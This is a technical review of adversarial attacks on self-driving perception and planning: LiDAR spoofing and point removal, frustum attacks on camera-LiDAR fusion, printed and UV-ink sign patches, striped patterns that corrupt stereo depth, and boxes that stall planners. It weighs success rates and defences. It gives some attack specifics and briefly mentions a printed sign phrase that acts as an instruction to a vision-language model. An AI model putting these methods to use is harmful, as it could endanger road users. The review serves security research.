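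Any defence has to reject nearly empty boxes without losing real cars that are far away or mostly hidden. Kobayashi and colleagues report that their defence, BBValidator, stopped every attack while keeping detection accuracy high.

They argue that people are less likely to notice or remove a flat sheet than a solid object, especially if the attacker lays it when there is little traffic. That seems optimistic for a 5 m mirror in the middle of a lane, which would reflect the sky or passing headlights and be visible to most drivers. They might drive over it anyway, but their wheels would leave dirt and creases. Even the clean sheet removed only 84% of the points at one distance, probably because its handmade surface was uneven. An operator would see an odd, shiny patch and no car in the camera image.

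### Tape on the sensor

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" that works on both LiDARs and cameras. The attacker has to place a particular kind of tape over the sensor, according to *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026). This short summary doesn't report a success rate, a distance or the effect on driving, so it is evidence that the attacker needs access to the sensor, but not of how much harm the attack can do.

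The name suggests that the tape bends the light and makes objects appear in the wrong direction. If so, even a 1° shift would make a car 50 m away appear almost 0.9 m to the side, about a quarter of a typical lane's width. The measured distances would stay nearly correct, so the scan could look normal to a person or program that doesn't compare it with a map or another sensor.

The attacker has to touch the vehicle once, which is easier than breaking into its computer but harder than leaving a mirror at a junction. Laskov points out that the sensors are within reach from outside and that owners rarely check them for tape, which is probably true of private cars. But a robotaxi operator that cleans its sensors between shifts has a good chance of finding the tape, and the vehicle's own cameras might record the person who put it there. Passers-by would notice the attack only if they saw someone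 applying the tape, since few of them know what a clean LiDAR looks like.

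## Do corrupted scans mislead a complete, current driving system?

Corrupted scans have misled complete driving systems in simulators and at low speed on test roads, as in the Apollo and Autoware tests described earlier. But those systems ran open-source software, not the software of a commercial robotaxi. Most studies examine only the detector's output. Several programs process that output before it reaches the brakes, and each can remove an error or make it worse.

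### Where an error can die out

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how each attack's errors would spread through a vehicle. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led ATLAS.) Two experts traced each attack separately and then settled their differences, so the results are informed judgements rather than measurements.

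A phantom car must pass through four stages before the vehicle reacts to it. Sensor fusion combines the LiDAR with cameras and sometimes radar, and a camera image of an empty lane can outweigh the false points. The tracker may drop an object that appears only once or jumps around. A prediction program then estimates where each tracked object will go. The planner brakes if the object is in the vehicle's path or soon will be, so a phantom two lanes away may not affect the driving even if the detector reports it with high confidence.

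Prediction can also help the attacker. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it difficult to place a phantom within 5 m of a modern sensor, where it would trigger braking directly. A phantom farther away can also cause braking if it seems to be moving into the vehicle's path, because the prediction program then predicts a collision. To create this apparent movement, the attacker needs to place false points along a believable path over many consecutive scans.

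To hide a car, an attack mainly has to keep working for long enough. The Waymo baseline tracker described earlier drops a well-established track only after ten consecutive misses. If misses in successive scans were independent, an attack that works on half of all scans would produce ten in a row in about one of every 1,000 runs of ten scans. An attack that works on 90% of scans would do so in 35% of runs, and one that works on 99% of scans would do so in 90% of runs. Real misses tend to cluster because conditions change little in a tenth of a second, so the true chances are probably higher. Still, an attack that fools the detector on half of all scans may rarely make the tracker drop a car it is already following.

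### Nine detectors on the same streets

The ATLAS benchmark covers only the detection stage, but its detectors are much newer than those in most attack studies. Zhang and colleagues took 195 Waymo drives of about 20 seconds each and made twelve attacked versions of each, totaling more than 460,000 scans. Six versions add a phantom vehicle and six hide a real one. The attacks switch on and off every 32 scans.

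To create the phantoms, they copied the points of a recorded vehicle to a place 15 to 20 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side, and used ray casting to delete the points behind it. The easiest setting for the detectors uses 100 to 200 points and the hardest uses 500 to 1,000. With the scan geometry described earlier, the rear of a real car returns about 1,250 points at 15 m and 700 at 20 m, so the hardest phantoms have a nearly realistic number of points and the easiest have far too few. Some phantoms keep a constant distance from the self-driving vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside it, and others stay in one place on the road.

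The removal attack hides a vehicle by deleting 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide, centred on the target. Both attacks use the 0.7 overlap rule from the parked-car example. A phantom attack succeeds if any predicted box reaches that overlap, and a removal attack succeeds if none does.

The phantom column below gives results for 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road, the hardest setting. The clean score is the detector's average precision without an attack.

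| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | Phantom accepted | Vehicle hidden, 20° sector | Vehicle hidden, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
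| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |

The near-perfect results for the 20° sector are unsurprising because that setting deletes every point in the sector. The wider sector keeps 10% of its points, and there CenterPoint missed 77% of the vehicles while PTT missed only 50%.

Phantoms worked less reliably. The detectors accepted between 7% and 23% of those with 100 to 200 points. In most settings, at least a fifth of the accepted phantoms had a confidence above 0.7, so a stricter confidence threshold would not remove them all. Average precision, the usual benchmark score, would hardly reveal the problem. MSF-8f accepted more than half of the hardest phantoms, yet its score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one false car makes little difference among so many real ones.

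LoGoNet, which also uses camera images, still accepted 37% of the hardest phantoms and missed every vehicle in the 20° test. Zhang and colleagues point out that it uses the images to enrich its LiDAR measurements and never explicitly checks whether the two sensors agree. Adding a camera to a detector therefore does not necessarily provide a check on the LiDAR.

All of these attacks are simulations based on published hardware figures, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real equipment to future work. The simulated phantoms depend on precise injection, which nobody had shown on a sensor with random firing times. The removal rates come from roadside tests by Sato and colleagues and seem to match one sensor, the Hesai AT128. ATLAS deletes 90% of the points in a 60° sector, but the Hesai XT32 lost only 38% in a window of that width.

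The simulated laser also fails to fire in some scans, as the real one did, and the benchmark excludes those scans from the removal success rate. The 94% to 100% range therefore measures how often the attack works when the laser fires. The overall rate would be lower, and the scans in which the laser doesn't fire would give a tracker the chance to recover.

### Why do better detectors accept more phantoms?

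Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the number of scans a detector uses matters more than its clean score. They conclude instead that detectors with better clean scores resist removal but are more easily fooled by phantoms. DSVT, which uses one scan, accepts fewer phantoms than the four-scan CenterPoint-4f, even though its clean score is almost 5 points higher. In the closest comparison, between the two versions of CenterPoint, adding three earlier scans raised the share of accepted phantoms from 32% to 45% and lowered the share of hidden vehicles in the 60° test from 77% to 59%.

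CenterPoint-4f combines the points of four scans into one cloud, which would explain both changes. Points accumulate both on a partly erased car, which has few in each scan, and on a phantom that stays in one place.

Zhang and colleagues instead prefer an explanation based on how detectors learn. Many training programs copy cars from one scan and paste them into others to give the detector more examples. The pasted cars can break the rules of a real scan, for example by appearing behind a wall that should hide them. A phantom looks much like a pasted car, so a detector that has learned well from such data may accept it.

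To test this, Zhang and colleagues added a memory module called LOT to PHiM. LOT estimates which parts of the scene should be occupied and filters out doubtful measurements before detection. It works within a single scan, so errors can't build up over time. The share of accepted phantoms still rose in five of six settings, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and fell by 0.6 points in the sixth. The researchers think this supports the training explanation.

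The support is weak. LOT also raised PHiM's clean score from 49.0 to 54.3, so the test mostly repeats the original observation that a better detector accepts slightly more phantoms. Both versions were trained on only a twentieth of the Waymo data. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would train the same detector with and without pasted cars. If both CenterPoints were trained on pasted cars, those cars alone also wouldn't explain the gap between them.

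Earlier scans offer limited protection against removal because the detectors rely mostly on the newest scan. With a 40° sector, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of vehicles after one attacked scan and 90% after four. On the first clean scan afterwards, its miss rate fell to about 15%, although three of the four scans it used were still corrupted. PTT's fell from about 85% to 10%. If a truck blocks the attacker's laser for a tenth of a second, the detector will usually find the hidden car again at once, and the tracker will get a new match.

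### A false car in line with a real one

A separate comparison of camera and LiDAR detections should catch a phantom in an empty lane. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first confirmed that fusion helps in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. When they placed false points without regard to the camera, three of four fusion detectors accepted the phantom in fewer than about 5% of cases. The fourth, EPNET, did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

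They then found a way to get false LiDAR points past a check against the camera image. A single camera measures direction but not distance, so a car's box in the image could belong to a nearby small object or a distant large one. All the positions that fit the box form a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. A section of this pyramid is called a frustum. If the attacker puts false points inside the frustum, 7 m behind the real car, they appear in the same part of the image as the car. A program that projects the LiDAR points onto the image and looks for a matching object will match the false points to the car.

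In one example, 20 false points placed about 7 m behind a real car caused Frustum PointNet, a fusion detector, to report a car at the false position and none at the real one. The false points were scattered at random, while the real car, 25 m away, had 238 points. Frustum PointNet first finds the car in the camera image, then searches for its points in the pyramid of space covered by that image detection. It is designed for one object per pyramid, so when it selected the false cluster, it missed the real car.

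The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but nothing about the detector. Random clusters worked about as well as the outline of a car, which makes the attack less sensitive to imprecise equipment. The attack is easiest to set up with the laser in line with both vehicles, for example on a car in the same lane.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI scans. For target cars 15 to 40 m away, they could create a false detection for nearly 100% of targets with every detector. At 35 m, they could make six of the seven detectors miss about half of the real cars. However, they counted a target as vulnerable if any tested combination of point count and placement worked, using 2 to 200 points placed from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. An attacker on the road can't try every combination, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

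### From the false car to the brakes

Hallyburton and colleagues also followed the error further than most studies do, by passing Frustum PointNet's detections to a Kalman filter, a common tracking method. The filter predicts each object's next position, rejects measurements too far from the prediction, and uses the rest to correct its estimate. The attacker therefore has to move the false car in small steps.

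In the first case, a car stood at a junction 35 m away. The attacker added ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds to make a car seem to accelerate towards the vehicle. The detector and tracker accepted eight of the clusters, and the resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second.

The second case was a motorway at 90 km/h, where the tracker already had a precise estimate of the car in front. Five clusters over one second, each farther beyond the real car than the last, made that car seem to pull away. An adaptive cruise control might then speed up, even though the real gap hadn't widened. Hallyburton and colleagues showed the change in the track but didn't simulate the acceleration.

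Both cases favor the attacker, since the tracker kept only one track per pyramid and the detector reported only one object per pyramid. A system that also ran a separate LiDAR detector might still find the real car, because most of its points would remain.

Finally, the researchers tested Apollo with data from the LGSVL driving simulator. They could not change the simulated scans while the vehicle was driving, so they recorded a drive, added the false points and ran Apollo on the altered recording. Apollo mistook the points for a nearby object and made an emergency stop. The researchers then replayed its commands in the simulator. The test shows that false points can make Apollo brake, but it covers only one scene, and the attack could not respond to the vehicle's movement.

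The physical evidence is even more limited. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points at chosen distances behind a real car, but they used an old sensor, the VLP-16, and kept both it and the laser still. The later tests at 60 km/h solved much of the aiming problem, but did not solve how to add points to newer sensors' scans.

### Removing the points that matter most

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) also works on frustums, but uses the word to mean a vertical slice of the scan, 1° wide. The goal was to hide an object by corrupting as few slices as possible. The targets were PointPillars and SECOND, which use only LiDAR, so this is not a stronger version of the attack on camera fusion.

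They first measured which parts of an object the detector relies on. Their method moves the object's points in 25 steps from a reference position to their real positions, and adds up how strongly the detector's output responds at each step. They repeated this over many scans and combined the results into one map for all cars and another for all pedestrians. For cars, the edges mattered most. The attacker calculates the maps once and can use them on any car without a new optimisation.

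| Target | Slices corrupted | Guided by the map | Copy of the flooding attack | Copy of the 2023 removal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, nuScenes | 20 | 96.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Pedestrians, KITTI | 3 | 97.0% | 74.3% | 73.6% |

You and colleagues aimed digital copies of the two older attacks at the centre of the object, so some of the improvement may come from aiming at the edges instead. In another test on KITTI cars, guided selection reduced detection to zero with 30 slices, while random selection needed all 50 slices in the region.

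An attack using a map calculated from PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, more than the 88.1% hidden using SECOND's own map. This suggests that the two detectors depend on similar parts of a car, and that an attacker doesn't need the exact model to find them. The attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time with simulated aiming errors of several degrees.

It's less clear how much this would help on a road. Most of the car tests used cars 5 to 8 m away, a distance that a vehicle at 50 km/h covers in just over half a second. By then, a tracker would normally have been following the car for some time. At about 25 m, five slices hid 94.5% of cars, but the rear of a car at that distance is only about 5° wide, so five slices cover nearly all of it and using the map to choose them offers little advantage. The tests also measured only the detector's output and didn't include a camera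 or tracker, which might still have registered the car.

Guided selection may help more when the laser can corrupt only some of the points. You et al. simulated the lower removal rates measured at 50 km/h and attacked three slices of each pedestrian. Attacks with guided selection hid the pedestrian 92.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for attacks without it.

### What the defences cost or miss

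**Comparing sensors.** The camera check fails against a frustum attack because it compares directions but not distances. The remedy is a second distance measurement, from either radar or a pair of cameras. The LIFE defence uses paired cameras, but Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it compares only a small set of points and that the false cluster can fall between them. They based this argument on LIFE's design and the limitations its authors reported. They didn't run LIFE or test systems with radar.

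CARLO checks the geometry of a scan by looking for beams that pass through a supposedly solid car. It worked well against phantoms close to the vehicle but barely reduced the success of those at 30 m, because fewer beams cross a distant object. Against frustum attacks, between 92% and 100% of the successful phantoms evaded it, because the real car in front of the phantom already blocks most beams, leaving few points beyond the phantom. A stricter program could flag any points measured behind a solid car, though it would have to allow for beams that pass through windows.

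CARLO also gives attackers a new way to hide a real car, possibly without removing any of its points. False points behind the car make it look as if beams had passed through it, so CARLO rejects it as a phantom. In some tests, 200 randomly placed points made the system discard more than 40% of real cars 50 m away.

Programs that examine shadows have a different problem. Hallyburton et al. rebuilt one, Shadow-Catcher, and found that it missed 58% to 91% of the successful frustum attacks on fusion detectors and wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. Its designers had reported much better results, partly because they used the true bounding boxes instead of a detector's imperfect ones. You et al. rebuilt another shadow check, meant to reveal hidden objects, and it raised a false alarm in 61% of 7,481 ordinary KITTI scans. Natural gaps in the scans often looked like the shadow of a missing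 object. A careless reconstruction is less likely because one member of the team had co-written the original.

A program that compares successive scans can reject a car that suddenly appears 15 m ahead, since real cars don't do that. This works best against brief or unsteady attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues avoided this check by moving their phantom object gradually. Waiting for three extra scans to confirm an object also takes 0.3 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 4 m.

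Hidden objects are harder to check for than phantoms. You et al. note that existing defences of this kind, including the temporal check 3D-TC2, focus on phantoms. They check whether a detected object is real, so they have nothing to examine when the detector reports no object. A tracker can keep a record of a car that has just vanished, but it must also allow for cars that disappear behind a truck. It doesn't help if the attack starts before the car is first detected.

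A second LiDAR elsewhere on the vehicle may still measure a car that the attacker has hidden from the first. To create a phantom object, the attacker would need to put false points in the same position in each sensor's scan, even though the sensors view the scene from different places and fire at different times. This protection is weaker if the sensors are side by side, because the attacker's beam may reach both, or if they are the same model, because they share the same weaknesses. A second LiDAR does not help against a specially shaped object or a mat on the road, because both sensors measure those correctly.

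### When the vehicle gets its own position wrong

Some attacks target the vehicle's estimate of its own position rather than its detection of objects. Many vehicles find their position by matching the current scan to a stored map or to earlier scans, and false or missing points can make the wrong position look like the best match. If the estimate is half a metre too far left, the vehicle steers half a metre too far right to correct it, even if it detects every other car correctly. *MirrorDrift* uses moving mirrors to cause such errors, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues list several studies that use lasers. In their analysis, the vehicle usually drifts or leaves the road. Position estimates usually combine LiDAR with satellite navigation and motion sensors, though, so the error may fade unless the estimate relies mainly on LiDAR. The bad matches also have to persist, because the other sensors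 can correct a single one.

### How many studies test the whole system?

Few studies include even the first safeguard, sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 59 attacks on detection or localisation, of which only 4 (about 7%) had been evaluated with sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found a similar pattern in a second review with the same short title, *SoK*, which covered 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. The attack altered the raw sensor input in 41 of them and targeted the fusion stage in only 6. Most of the studies used recorded data or simulation, and fewer included physical tests.

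These figures don't count whole-system tests, which could be even rarer. ATLAS, for example, includes a fusion detector but stops before tracking. The second review's figures are also approximate because its main table contains errors. It lists Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum study under the CARLA simulator and the KAIST dataset, but the study used LGSVL and KITTI.

Khan and colleagues also criticise studies that recommend fusion as a defence against single-sensor attacks without testing it. Such tests matter because fusion almost completely stopped carelessly placed phantoms but failed against the frustum attack, which places phantoms in line with a real car.

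Even the whole-system tests may not apply to some newer vehicles. Apollo and Autoware use separate programs for detection, tracking and planning. Zhang, Luo and colleagues assume the same design in their analysis and leave out end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Such a network may have no separate tracker that drops a car only after ten misses, or planner that ignores a phantom two lanes away. It might learn similar safeguards from its training data, but the results for Apollo and Autoware can't show whether it does.

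## How practical are these attacks compared with printed adversarial patches?

Printed patches are cheap and keep working without an operator, so they are easier to deploy than most of the LiDAR attacks above. But they are much less reliable than their published success rates suggest. In the widest test on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, traffic sign and car failed every time. LiDAR attacks have not had an equivalent test, so it's hard to say whether they would do better.

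### From an image file to a printed sheet

To design a patch, the attacker takes photographs of the target, such as a stop sign, and chooses which part the patch may cover. The optimisation then adjusts the colours in that area to minimise

average over t of J(f(t(x, p))) + λ · N(p).

Here x is the photograph, p is the patch, f is the image model, and J is a loss that falls as the model gets closer to the error the attacker wants. Each t is a random change in distance, angle or lighting. Averaging over many such changes, a method called Expectation over Transformation, favours a pattern that keeps working as the camera approaches. N is a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists both methods among the usual ways to make a patch work in the physical world.

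Like printed patches, the shaped objects described earlier rely on averaging over positions and angles. But a patch is easier to manufacture, because a printer can put the optimised colours directly onto a flat sheet. The camera then records them with some blur, distortion and change in brightness. An optimised point cloud is harder to reproduce physically, because a LiDAR scanning a manufactured surface would not record exactly the same points.

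Printing still makes an adversarial patch less effective. Ji and colleagues write that physical attacks usually need much larger changes than digital ones because lighting and viewing angle vary. Larger changes are also easier to see, so attackers have to balance making the attack reliable against keeping it hard to notice.

### Hiding a stop sign long enough

A patch on a stop sign, like an attack that hides a parked car, has to keep working while the vehicle approaches. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether earlier patches could do this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and ran four image detectors on the video to get a detection rate for each stretch of the approach. They then used these rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, the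 planner from Baidu's Apollo and a standard speed controller.

At 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), the simulated vehicle never crossed the stop line, in ten runs for each speed and attack. Yet the attacks had success rates of up to 71.2% against the detectors alone. That highest figure belongs to RP2, which uses black-and-white stickers, against the YOLO v2 detector. The detection rates behind it are revealing:

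| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign detected | Sign with RP2 patch detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% success rate is the average share of misses over nine stretches of road, and in five of them the detector couldn't find an ordinary sign either. By the same calculation, a stop sign with no patch would score 66.4%. The patch clearly helped the attack only within 10 m, which is too late for a vehicle at 30 mph, since it needs about 15 m to stop. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

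The other attacks failed for a similar reason. In every case, the tracker had registered the sign before the vehicle reached its minimum braking distance. The simulation may overstate how easily a tracker registers a sign, because it dropped detections at random, whereas real misses tend to cluster.

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which adapts existing attacks to the sizes at which a sign appears as the vehicle approaches and to the distance at which the vehicle must brake. In the same kind of simulation, it raised the rate of stop-sign violations from zero to around 70%. The earlier patches therefore failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, and their failure is only weak evidence that a new attack would fail.

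### Four commercial cars

The same group next tested patches on commercial cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each came from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States and could recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs or both.

The researchers had no access to the cars' software. They designed patches against two publicly available detectors, using three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), and hoped the patches would transfer to the cars. That made six patches for each type of sign. They drove towards each patched sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Car 2 was the only model that recognised both types of sign.

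| Car | Patches that hid the stop sign | Patches that hid the 25 mph sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | – | No |
| 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | – | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | – | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful patches hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. The success rate over all 30 combinations was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had fooled a commercial car in its own paper but failed on all four cars in this test.

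The last column shows what Wang and colleagues call **spatial memorization**. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. The Waymo baseline tracker described earlier drops an object after a second without a match, but these cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it.

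If a car remembers each sign it detects, hiding one is much harder, because a single detection anywhere on the approach defeats the attack. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks with memory included, some success rates fell from between 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%, even with full knowledge of the model. Memory makes false signs more effective. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a poster that fools it 10% of the time, it detects the false sign at least once in 65% of approaches.

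But memory can't fully explain why the patches failed on commercial cars. Car 1 had no such memory and resisted all six patches, while car 2 had it and was the only car fooled. Poor transfer between models probably explains much of the difference, as it did for point clouds.

The tests may also have favoured the car because they were slower than normal driving. The test site, a rooftop car park, had a 5 mph speed limit, so the car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m. At 25 mph it would take less than five seconds and have far fewer chances to detect the sign. The tests recorded only what the car displayed, so they don't show whether a car that brakes for signs by itself would have driven through.

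Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, which seems too high. To keep the cars anonymous, they name five possible brands and add up the sales of all five, although they tested only four. They also count every car of a brand as if it had the same system.

### Patches that are harder to notice

Ji and colleagues restrict their patch to the edge of a sign, whereas most patches cover the part that drivers look at, such as the number or the arrow. Their program finds the sign's outline, and a neural network fills a band along it with a pattern that matches the sign's colours and texture. The best success rate was 90%. They also printed samples, photographed them from various distances and angles, and report that the attack kept working. However, they attacked classifiers, whereas a car also has to find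 the sign and takes many pictures of it.

A printed patch also affects every vulnerable vehicle that passes, so people have more chances to notice a problem. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with fluorescent ink, which is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow. The attacker paints the sign in advance and switches on a lamp when the chosen vehicle approaches, either by remote control from the roadside or from a nearby car. In low light, the attack made models misread a sign or detect a false one more than 98% of the time, and hid a real sign at least 87.81% of the time. It still worked against five common defences.

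In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the ink costs less than $100, while attacks that project a pattern onto the sign cost more than $500. But adding a lamp means the attacker again needs equipment near the road at the right moment, which a printed patch doesn't require. Although the ultraviolet light is invisible, a driver at night could see the glow and notice that something was wrong with the sign. The glow would be harder to see in daylight, which is presumably why the main result is for low light.

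A printed sign can also work through its words. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes CHAI, a 2026 attack in which a model that reads text in its surroundings treats a phrase such as "proceed onward" as an instruction.

### Stripes that change the distance

All the patches described so far change what an image model recognises. A printed patch can also change the distances measured by a vehicle that uses **stereo cameras**, two side-by-side cameras that produce a depth for each pixel. These depths can be converted into a point cloud.

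An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, called the disparity, shrinks with distance. The depth is

z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 m apart, an object at 10 m has a disparity of 30 pixels. To measure this, the program has to find the same spot in both images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a disparity of 20 or 40 matches almost as well as 30. The first would put the object at 15 m and the second at 7.5 m.

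A repeating pattern alone is a weak attack when it covers only a patch. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed such a pattern 7 m from the camera in KITTI images, and a recent stereo model estimated its depth at 7.1 m. When they left regular horizontal and vertical gaps between the repeated elements, the estimate rose to 14.1 m. Their full attack optimises the pattern and the gaps together, aiming for a disparity of zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. In the three cases with the clearest figures, it worked on 55% to 97% of the patch's pixels, depending on the stereo model. A patch designed on one model also disturbed four others.

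Xing and colleagues printed the patch at 0.89 by 1.26 m and photographed it with a phone, which they moved 30 cm between the two pictures. The board still appeared too far away, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests, which they attribute to changes in lighting and imprecise photography. The patch also disturbed a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense D435i, from several angles. They present this result as depth images rather than error rates.

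Other researchers have tested patches in conditions closer to driving. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a small ground vehicle with cameras at typical SUV height approached printed patches from 10 m to 2 m, taking about 144 image pairs per test. It carried no LiDAR, so the reference distances were also estimated from the images. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with an optimised texture. In simulation, the texture made a human figure blend into the background of the depth map.

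The most recent result is in University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026), which reports that stripes and similar patterns disrupted several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system located part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. Because this test used a projector, Xing and colleagues' work is better evidence for what a print can do. The announcement gives no success rate or speed.

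Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong depth. They also modified the AI models, and tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle.

A LiDAR measures distance by timing its own light, not by matching images, so stripes should have little effect on it. The attack is still relevant to vehicles that also have paired cameras, because a second distance measurement from such cameras was one proposed remedy for LiDAR phantoms in line with a real car. An attacker who can place false LiDAR points and put a striped print on that car might corrupt both measurements, although none of these studies tested the combination.

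### Five kinds of attack side by side

The table combines the results for patches with those for the attacks in earlier sections. A question mark means the studies discussed so far give no figure or test.

| | Digital edits | Shaped objects | Laser spoofing | Mirrors or mats | Printed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | A user account, or a breach of the sensor, vehicle or data link | The road, a car roof or a pedestrian | Roadside with a clear view of the sensor | Roadside or road surface | Surface of the sign or object |
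| **Cost and skill** | Cost ?; a vehicle breach needs much more skill than an upload | Cost ?; design needs expertise unless everyday objects are enough | About $2,300 in parts and $11,400 in other equipment; specialist team | About $60 for mirrors, mats ?; careful placement | Under $100; easy to print, harder to design |
| **Knowledge of the model** | None to delete or insert a whole car; usually needed for subtle edits | Usually full, with some transfer | None for flooding, but some knowledge of the sensor helps | None for mirrors; a similar model or a published size for mats | Full, or a substitute model and luck |
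| **Duration** | As long as access lasts | While the object is in view | While the beam reaches the sensor | Stays in place, but a phantom lasts about a second per pass | Until someone removes it |
| **Choice of victim** | Yes | Limited | Yes | Very limited | No, except with fluorescent ink or projection |
| **Visibility** | None on the street | Visible; one cone looked about as normal as a real one in photographs | Beam invisible, device visible | Visible; reactions of passers-by ? | Usually visible; reactions of passers-by ? |
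| **Traces left** | ? | The object | Noise in saved scans after flooding | The mirror or mat | The print or ink |
| **Most realistic test** | Apollo on an altered recording | Real LiDAR for detection; Apollo in simulation for crashes | Small Autoware vehicle at 5 to 15 km/h; real sensors at 60 km/h with a human driver | Car driven by Autoware at 8 km/h; mats on real LiDARs only | Four commercial cars at 8 km/h, sign display only |

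The last row matters most when comparing success rates. The laser hid a pedestrian almost every time in the best tests at 60 km/h, while patches worked in only 6.67% of combinations on commercial cars. But the laser tests used a known sensor and a detector the researchers could run themselves, and patches also did well under such conditions. The laser's success rate might also fall sharply in tests on four unfamiliar commercial vehicles.

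The main advantage of patches is that they take less effort. An attacker can print dozens of them, stick them up at night and leave. Each one works on every vulnerable vehicle until someone takes it down, whereas a laser affects a vehicle only while its operator keeps it running. Other sensors also have difficulty correcting a misread sign. LiDAR can measure the sign's shape but can't normally read it, so the vehicle has to rely on the camera or on a map that already contains the sign.

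A patch works only if it exploits something the victim's image model has learned, and the attacker usually can't find out in advance whether it does. Flooding lasers and mirrors avoid this problem because they change the measured geometry before any model processes it. Retraining the image model may defeat a particular patch, but it won't restore points that a flooding laser has erased. Laser and mirror attacks are therefore the more serious threat to a vehicle whose software is unknown, if the attacker can manage the sensor, line of sight and timing.

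Mirrors are cheap, like patches, and work independently of the model, like lasers, but their effect is brief and depends on the site. As Bouferroum and colleagues describe the threat, the attacker sets everything up beforehand and can't control the path or speed of the approaching vehicle. Shaped objects are the most similar to patches, since both usually need a model to optimise against and stay in the scene as evidence, but a large object is harder to make and transport than a sheet of paper.

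### Would a cardboard box do?

An attacker who only wants to stop a self-driving vehicle can put something in front of it. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, found that the obstacle doesn't have to be in the vehicle's path. Their testing program, PlanFuzz, searches for harmless objects that make a driving system give up a manoeuvre it could safely complete. The vehicle detects these objects correctly, and the error is in the planner.

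For example, when the Apollo 5.0 planner checks whether a lane is passable, it adds a 0.4 m safety margin to the obstacles on each side and then requires at least 2.11 m of free width, the default width of the vehicle. Suppose a lane is 2.7 m wide and a cardboard box stands just outside each edge. The margins reduce the free width to 1.9 m, so the planner treats the lane as blocked, although the vehicle would fit with about 30 cm to spare on each side.

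PlanFuzz found nine such flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the vehicle permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In the case studies, boxes or parked bicycles completely off the road left the vehicle stopped on an empty road or in front of an empty junction. These tests used simulation and recorded sensor data. Finding the flaws required the planner's code, but exploiting a known flaw requires only the boxes.

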